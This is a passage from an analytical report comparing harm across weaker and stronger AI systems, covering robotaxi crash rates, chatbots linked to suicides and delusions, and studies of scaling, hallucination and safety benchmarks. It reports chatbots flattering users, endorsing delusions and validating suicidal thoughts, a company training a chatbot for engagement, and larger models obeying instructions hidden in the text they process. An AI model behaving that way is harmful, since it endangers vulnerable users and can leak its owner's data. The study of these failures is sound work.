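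The researchers had to make subjective decisions, but the gap is too large for small mistakes to explain. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and about half of human crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo supplied the mileage, but it would have had to overstate the figure more than threefold to erase the difference.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. That comparison uses 14 Waymo crashes with known injuries. Another seven had unknown severity, and if all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72 percent. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, as 31 of the 64 in the police-reportable crashes were. Some of the reduction therefore comes from having fewer people in the cars to get hurt, which is a real benefit but not a result of better driving.

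Waymo has since extended the results on its safety page to 271.3 million driverless miles through June, an update it announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

| City | Waymo crashes, 2021–24 (IIHS) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | Difference in injury crashes to June 2026 (Waymo) |
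|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −84% |
| All cities | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −82%, including Atlanta |

Austin looks like an exception in the IIHS study, but its rate is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, so one fewer crash would have halved it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and its injury rate is now well below that of human drivers.

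The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. In the last column, Waymo counts only injury crashes, adds an allowance for those that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Those choices are reasonable, but they raise the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 in the IIHS study. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison with the lower IIHS figure, Waymo's own injury crash rate of 0.67 would be 55 percent lower.

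There is less evidence on deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but this is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a human fleet covering Waymo's 50 million miles would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's larger dataset helps, but it combines deaths with serious injuries.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe", since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Even a low crash rate can produce a lot of harm over enough miles. At 0.67 per million miles, Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more over the same distance, but this assumes that its taxis replaced human driving. If they add traffic instead, the benefit would be smaller.

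### Uber and Cruise

A system's level says nothing about whether it drives well, as the records of two of Waymo's former competitors show.

In March 2018, a car that Uber was developing for Level 4 hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a human supervisor to intervene, but the supervisor was looking at a phone. Although the car was designed to eventually drive without a supervisor, it still depended on one at the time of the crash, as a Level 2 car does.

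Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had already removed the supervisor from its taxis. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it pulled toward the curb and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but almost any human driver would have known not to move the car with someone underneath it.

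Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. But they couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate because they had usable mileage only for Waymo. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. A company with a good record has more reason to publish, and companies with bad crashes may leave the business, so Waymo's results probably make Level 4 look safer than it has been across all operators. Those results support setting minimum performance requirements for driverless cars, but they don't justify trusting every Level 4 car.

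### Whether autonomy made the difference

The IIHS studies do not establish that Level 4 is safer than Level 2, because each used a different comparison. Cicchino compared Nissans and BMWs with similar cars that lacked partial automation, mainly on highways. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers of vehicles of all kinds and ages, on other roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and nobody had the mileage data needed to adjust for this.

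Waymo's cars also differ from a privately owned Tesla or Nissan in their sensors, maintenance and operating area, and remote staff can assist them. Most importantly, they are much more capable drivers than the early Level 2 systems. Because capability and autonomy rose together, we can't use the low crash rate to isolate the effect of autonomy. Taking the driver out of a car with Autopilot would almost certainly cause more crashes. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with the claim that autonomy increases harm with all else equal, but it doesn't fit the claim that more autonomous systems, as companies deploy them, do more harm per use.

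The evidence that partial automation is worst is weaker. Studies of attention show why it could be, and NHTSA's investigations show that inattentive supervision has killed people. But Cicchino's study is compatible with partial automation making little difference to crashes, or preventing some.

Better data may already exist. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 didn't happen in driverless operation, and in most or all of those someone was supervising from inside the car. If Waymo also published its supervised mileage, researchers could compare similar cars with and without a person at the wheel, though they would have to account for companies using supervisors mostly for newer software and unfamiliar places. NHTSA has also asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. Combined with matching crash data and records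 of the roads driven, those figures would allow a much fairer test of Level 2 than any so far.

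## Chatbots linked to deaths and delusions

A car that drives badly can hurt people directly, but a chatbot produces only text, so the harm depends on what someone believes or does after reading it. The user is also often the only person who could catch a mistake. The c in the harm formula then depends on that user's judgment, and in the worst cases the user is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

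Since 2023, families and state governments have linked chatbots to deaths and delusions. The chatbots range from a small open model to the world's most popular AI product, so readers can compare weak and strong systems on one kind of harm. Most of the evidence about individual cases comes from relatives and lawsuits, and the companies have disputed the claims or settled without admitting liability.

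### A small model and a death in Belgium

In early 2023, a Belgian father of two who had become very anxious about the climate died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*, which summarizes a report in the newspaper La Libre, describes how Eliza almost always followed his reasoning, tried to convince him that he loved it more than his wife, and didn't try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts.

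His widow is convinced he would still be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist agrees. They knew him well, but his wife was already worried about his mental state before the conversations became intense, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The chatbot's founder replied that his team was working on safety, and the app began directing people who mentioned suicide to prevention services. But when reporters tried it for Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), it gave them dangerous information about suicide with very little prompting.

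Eliza ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It was far weaker than the best models at the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, scored 86.4 percent on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and even its predecessor scored 70 percent, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

But Chai Research, the company behind the app, had made GPT-J very good at keeping people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The company trained GPT-J on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It then trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. GPT-J drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one the second model scored highest. In live tests, conversations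 became up to 70 percent longer, and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30 percent.

The paper shows that the company was optimizing for engagement. One of the company's scoring methods counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote back, so a reply that kept a desperate person talking would count as a success. The paper doesn't establish which version the Belgian man used.

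### Character.AI's role play with teenagers

Character.AI let people chat with companion characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google, alleging that long, intimate conversations on the platform led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to take his own life (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Another family alleged that a chatbot encouraged their 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

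In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several of these cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. The settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

Character.AI's main response, announced in October 2025, was to ban people under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. The families' lawyers worried about how the company would enforce the ban, and about teenagers suddenly losing characters they had come to depend on. The company filed for bankruptcy a year later. In *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General warns, on behalf of 40 attorneys general, that the limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

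### GPT-4o and the lawsuits against OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic (too quick to flatter and agree with users). The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

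OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the mistake happened. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update liked it.

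The update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over months. In lawsuits, plaintiffs allege more broadly that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for his death.

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice, and promotes or fails to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy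 and imitated human emotion to make people dependent. A state could probably win on the safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (Newsroom America (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). It introduced a version for teenagers with parental controls in August. It also says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or other practical purposes (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures describe typical teenagers rather than the unusual ones the lawsuits are about.

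In a similar case, a North Carolina couple sued Google, alleging that its main model, Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop, led her into a "life-threatening obsession" (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

### How a conversation can make a crisis worse

A chatbot has to be fluent enough for someone to confide in it, and GPT-J already was. A chatbot whose training rewards replies that people like will tend to agree with them. Someone with a delusion may take the agreement as confirmation and write something more extreme, which the chatbot agrees with too. A friend might become alarmed after a few days of this, but a chatbot may not detect the danger, or may detect it without having been trained to respond.

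Better reasoning doesn't necessarily stop this. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) read the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, and found that it often excused harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. In one conversation, which the user may not have thought was a story, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

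### What happened when newer models replaced older ones

OpenAI published its own measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians. It tested the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type, using an automated grader to check whether the replies met OpenAI's standards. Clinicians also compared the October version with GPT-4o on a smaller set.

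| Type of conversation | Failures, GPT-5 in August | Failures, GPT-5 in October | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% | 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 42% |

OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. It also wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and ran the test. The clinicians provide some independent support, but they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

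The most useful comparison is between the two versions of GPT-5, which were seven weeks apart. The August version did best on self-harm, which OpenAI had long included in its standard safety tests, and much worse on psychosis and emotional reliance, which OpenAI was only then adding to them. This suggests that how well a model handled a crisis depended heavily on whether its developer had worked on that problem.

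Moore and colleagues ran a better independent test. They collected chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. In this table, "delusional" replies also include those that make false claims about the chatbot's sentience or abilities, or that discuss metaphysical themes.

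| Model | Version | Delusional replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 32% | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 50% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 49% | 32.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 16% | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | March 2026 | 11% | 0.2% | 69.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 70% | 62.3% | 37.4% |
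| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 2026 | 13% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (large) | 2026 | 29% | 19.4% | 14.0% |

OpenAI's models became more likely to endorse delusions, then much less likely. GPT-4o did so twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-5.4 almost never did. But GPT-4o was also more likely than GPT-4 Turbo to discourage self-harm, so a model can get worse on one measure and better on another. The small Qwen model endorsed few delusions but was the worst in the table at discouraging self-harm, so calling it either safer or more dangerous than the large Qwen model would be misleading.

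Eighteen people can't represent all users, although the main comparisons between models still held when the researchers left out any one person. The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the peak at GPT-4o. The researchers chose them because the chatbot had behaved badly, and nearly two-thirds originally came from GPT-4o. However, GPT-4.1 did almost as badly, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole peak.

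Long conversations remain a weakness even for GPT-5.4. It failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and 41.1 percent when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages. OpenAI had estimated that its October 2025 models remained over 95 percent reliable in long conversations. The tests differ too much for the results to contradict each other directly, but the increase Moore and colleagues found is a good reason not to rely on short tests.

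In a different test, later versions of GPT-5 did worse than the original. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12 percent of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.1 and 29 percent for GPT-5.2. The study appears to come from the maker of Ash, a mental health chatbot that gave harmful replies to 0.4 percent. That is a reason to distrust the comparison with Ash, but it doesn't obviously explain the differences between the GPT-5 versions.

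Some results favor stronger models. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models on simulated crises based on real cases, collecting 147,120 replies. On average, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7 percent of its replies, compared with 57.2 percent for Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model from Google. Different companies trained the two models, so the gap could reflect differences in training as much as ability.

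Newer models from different companies still respond very differently. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes a simulated conversation with a suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 responded to the danger in their first replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and offered distractions without referring her for help. Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. These are single examples, so they can't establish how common each kind of failure is.

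### Does harm peak in persuasive models with poor judgment?

One interpretation of these results is that chatbots of intermediate capability are the most dangerous, because they are persuasive but have poor judgment. A very weak chatbot wouldn't win anyone's trust, and a very strong one would recognize a crisis and respond well.

Delusional replies rose and then fell from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, which fits this idea. If bad replies are a fair stand-in for harm, this pattern is also a clear exception to the claim that harm per use always rises with capability.

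But harm doesn't seem to peak at any particular level of capability. Grok 4.20 is much more capable than GPT-4o, yet it endorsed delusions far more often, and about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4, a model from the same month. OpenAI also cut GPT-5's failure rate on psychosis and mania from 73 to 8 percent in seven weeks, without a new generation of models. More capability may make it easier to train a model to have good judgment, but it doesn't guarantee that a company will do so.

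The Belgian case also makes it hard to find the lower end of the curve relating harm to capability. If GPT-J was fluent enough to gain a man's trust, almost every chatbot people use today is above that level.

### Or does it follow user numbers and product choices?

Alternatively, harm may depend on how many people use a chatbot and how the company designs it, regardless of how capable the model is. Chai chose replies that prolonged conversations, and Character.AI offered role play to teenagers. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

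The same model can behave differently in different products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o with simulated delusional users, both in ChatGPT and through the interface that software developers use. In some ChatGPT conversations, it calmed the user and recommended professional help. In one conversation through the developer interface, it was fully reinforcing the delusion within about ten exchanges. ChatGPT wasn't reliably safe either, since another ChatGPT conversation went wrong about halfway through.

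The difference may come from safeguards around the model. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was starting to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It later tested "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognize danger that becomes clear only over time.

Product choices explain a lot, but the model matters too. Moore and colleagues gave every model the same conversations, with no memory feature or age checks, and still found very large differences between models. The second explanation works best if training counts as a product choice, because a company decides whether to reward agreement and test for psychosis, just as it decides whether to admit 13-year-olds.

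### Why counting cases can't settle it

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If the public had learned of 10 ChatGPT-related deaths in 2023 and 60 in 2026 (both numbers are invented), known deaths would have risen sixfold while known deaths per user halved.

The rate per user might have fallen by more than half, because cases are easier to discover now. The Belgian widow found her husband's conversations only after his death, and families today are more likely to look. If one in ten cases became public in 2023 and one in two in 2026, the actual number of cases would have risen from 100 to 120, and the rate per user would have fallen by 90 percent.

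It is also hard to tell which deaths a chatbot caused. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users have conversations each week that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.8 million people out of 1.2 billion users. If users died by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 108,000 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1 percent, the difference would be more than 1,000 deaths a year, which nobody could detect by counting lawsuits.

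Both explanations also predict more cases between 2023 and 2025, when chatbots became more persuasive and gained users and features. The first predicts that harm per user fell after that, as the chatbots' judgment improved. But ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between April 2025 and September 2026, so total cases could have kept rising even if harm per user fell. People can also file lawsuits long after the conversations they describe.

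A randomized comparison would be much more informative. Chai's researchers assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version of their chatbot to see which kept people coming back. Researchers could use the same method to measure how often two versions handle a crisis badly, but they would need larger groups. OpenAI estimates a rate at which only about 15 of every 10,000 users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so a group of a million would include about 1,500. OpenAI already tests updates on small groups of users, and in April 2025 it released the sycophantic GPT-4o partly because those users liked it.

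## Experiments that compare weaker and stronger language models

The number of known deaths involving a chatbot depends on how the chatbot behaves, how many people use it, and how hard reporters look. An experiment can remove the last two influences by giving weaker and stronger models the same questions, but it can't isolate capability completely, because companies also train their models differently. Comparisons between different sizes of one model family are therefore usually the most informative.

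### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models learn by predicting text, and larger models predict it better, which usually makes them better at other tasks too. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks that break this pattern, with a top prize of $100,000. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The largest model took about 100,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. Of 99 submissions, 11 won the lowest prize and none met the criteria for a higher one.

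People find the winning tasks easy. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model has to complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the usual ending, "fonder". In another task, the model has to choose whether a beagle is *not* a "dog" or *not* a "pigeon". Small models answered roughly at random, while many larger ones chose "dog", apparently answering as if the "not" weren't there.

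The task closest to a real danger is to repeat or capitalize sentences while ignoring any instructions inside them. The smallest models couldn't repeat or capitalize the sentences. Somewhat larger ones could, but beyond a certain size the models became more likely to obey the instructions they were supposed to ignore, because a model must be fairly good at following instructions to do so. An assistant that obeyed instructions hidden in an email could leak its owner's private data.

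*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM model on the 11 winning tasks. The largest used about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks (a U-shaped curve), trended downward on four, and improved throughout on one.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
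|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Modus Tollens: recognize a valid logical argument | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Memo Trap: give a famous quote a new ending | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine: use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra: do arithmetic after misleading examples | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

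Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier distractor task, such as reciting the quote. A small model can't do either the intended task or the distractor, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor, and a large one can ignore it and do the intended task. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the beagle question well.

Scores that follow a U shape don't always recover fully. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. The smallest model's perfect score on Modus Tollens is probably an accident, since the correct answer was always "yes". OpenAI later supplied some results for GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

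Better prompting raised the largest PaLM model's score on Memo Trap from 40.2 to 82.5 percent when Wei and colleagues included one example with its reasoning written out. Current reasoning models work through problems by default, so these particular failures have mostly disappeared. But a trend among smaller models can still reverse among larger ones, for better or worse.

### From no answer to a wrong answer

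A wrong answer usually does more damage than no answer, but many tests score the two the same. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, counted them separately. They tested 32 models, including ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They phrased each question in 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

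Larger models and those with extra training to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions that other models had avoided. Among models without the extra training, larger ones gave considerably more wrong answers. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and models generally didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

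Much of the early models' avoidance consisted of text that didn't answer the question, which doesn't show that they could detect questions they couldn't answer. But a user who asks for a sum and gets an irrelevant sentence knows that something has gone wrong, so the chance *c* of catching the failure in the harm formula is close to 1.

Plausible wrong answers are harder to catch. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, and the risk of this was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

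### What newer models have changed

Zhou and colleagues didn't test models that use elaborate reasoning or outside tools, and the newest model they tested dates from 2023. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to training and grading that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25 percent chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average, and the model would score higher by saying "I don't know".

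Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of this kind in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Net scores run from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In the first results, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was answering 68 percent of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Its net score was therefore at least 36, even if it got all the other questions wrong. The company has revised the test since 2025, so comparing these scores gives only a rough measure of progress.

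The test also has a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. A different model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4 percent. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question, so this doesn't make MiniCPM5-1B more useful, but it does show that knowing more and declining when unsure are different skills.

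Other experiments also find no steady improvement with capability. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. It also found that more accurate models were better at identifying math problems that lacked information, but worse at declining questions about events after their training ended. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often internally represented whether a problem was solvable, but answered unsolvable ones anyway.

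This seems fairly easy to change. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models, or better. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. More capable models may therefore learn good judgment more easily, but companies still have to train them for it.

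### Which safety tests track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that are better in general also do better on safety tests. They studied 24 base models, trained mostly to predict text, and 22 chat models, which had further training. They scored each model's capability by combining its results on 14 tests in areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. A single underlying factor explained more than 70 percent of the variation in those results. They compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety test.

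The table gives results for chat models. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models were always safer on the test, and −1 means they were always less safe.

| Test | Safer behavior | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing facts over popular misconceptions | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Making ordinary moral judgments | 0.80 |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 0.55 |
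| MACHIAVELLI, power | Not seeking power in text-based games | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing six kinds of harmful request | −0.37 to 0.24 |
| Sycophancy | Not agreeing just to please the user | −0.73 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.87 to −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues worry that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They want researchers to focus on problems that scale alone won't solve. But if a test measures something that prevents harm, a high correlation between its scores and capability is good news, because the problem shrinks as models improve.

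The high scores may overstate how well models behave. A model can recognize the moral answer on a test and still behave badly when carrying out a task. The strong result on TruthfulQA could also be partly due to test questions leaking into training data. WMDP, in contrast, may overstate danger. It counts correct answers to knowledge questions as dangerous, so more knowledgeable models were almost bound to do worse, but a model that knows the answers may still refuse to give them.

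Training can also reverse a trend. More capable base models were somewhat more willing to help with cyberattacks (the correlation between capability and safety was −0.25), but more capable chat models were more likely to refuse. On a test of whether models write insecure code when given instructions, more capable models did worse in both groups, and the trend was stronger in chat models. The correlation was −0.43 in base models and −0.90 in chat models.

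The sycophancy result is from 2024, and newer models differ: GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed users' delusions, while Grok 4.20 often did.

### How harmful text varies with capability

A refusal rate measures how often a model produces something harmful, but not how bad it is. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models, in 15 categories such as fraud, harassment and weapons. They scored severity with an automated grader and with another model that chose the more harmful of two texts. They scored variety by combining differences in wording, meaning and topic.

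To measure capability, they used the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which model gave the better answer, and compared both scores with these ratings. Variety had a correlation of 0.55 with capability and a p-value of 0.018, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear 1.8% of the time if there were no real relationship. Severity had a weaker correlation of 0.35, and its p-value of 0.149 is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

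Ma and colleagues don't state how many models went into these correlations, but it is possible to work it out. The usual test for a correlation r among n models calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and converts t into a p-value. With all 23 models, the p-values would have been about 0.007 and 0.10. With 18, they are about 0.018 and 0.15, which match the published ones. The correlations therefore probably cover 18 models, perhaps because the others had no LMArena rating.

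With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval for variety runs from about 0.11 to 0.81, and for severity from about −0.14 to 0.70. These intervals overlap too much to conclude that variety follows capability more closely than severity does. The paper's summary describes both as growing with capability, which overstates the evidence for severity because its interval includes zero.

Comparing models within Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family avoids some of the differences between companies. Severity was 0.45 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 0.40 at 9 billion and 0.66 at 27 billion. It was slightly lower, at 0.61 and 0.63, for two models with more parameters in total but fewer in use at a time. Variety rose from 0.38 in the smallest model to 0.60 in the largest, with one dip in between.

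Ma and colleagues call all 23 models "frontier", but the list has no Anthropic models and only smaller or open ones from OpenAI and Google, so we can't learn much about the strongest models from their results. The scores also describe what a model writes once its safeguards have failed, without counting how often they fail, so a model whose safeguards almost never fail could score worse than one whose safeguards fail every day.

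### Do stronger models make more random errors?

A model can be wrong in the same way every time, or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model's mistakes are perfectly consistent and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

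Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 25 percent. If a stronger model has 0.05 for each, its total error is only 0.10, but its incoherence is 50 percent. The stronger model is less erratic in absolute terms despite its higher incoherence.

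The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, though not every model on every task. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This also held when the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions take longer.

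Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In an artificial task where small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point on a curve, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

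Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more through accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence partly supports this for long tasks, but an important gap is that they chose tasks with clear correct answers. They acknowledge that bias, meaning consistent error, could dominate if developers trained a model toward a badly chosen goal. They also tested models from 2025, and some of the strongest models of 2026 have misbehaved in ways that look deliberate.

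Random errors are easier to fix when a model only gives advice, because its answers can be averaged before anyone acts on them. Averaging answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, so four answers left about a quarter of it. An agent can't use this method after it has already taken an action, such as deleting a file. Comparing answers from different models also doesn't reveal errors they share. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families were nearly perfect overall but gave identical wrong answers to some of the hardest questions. On those questions, a doctor who used a second model to check the first would not have discovered the error.

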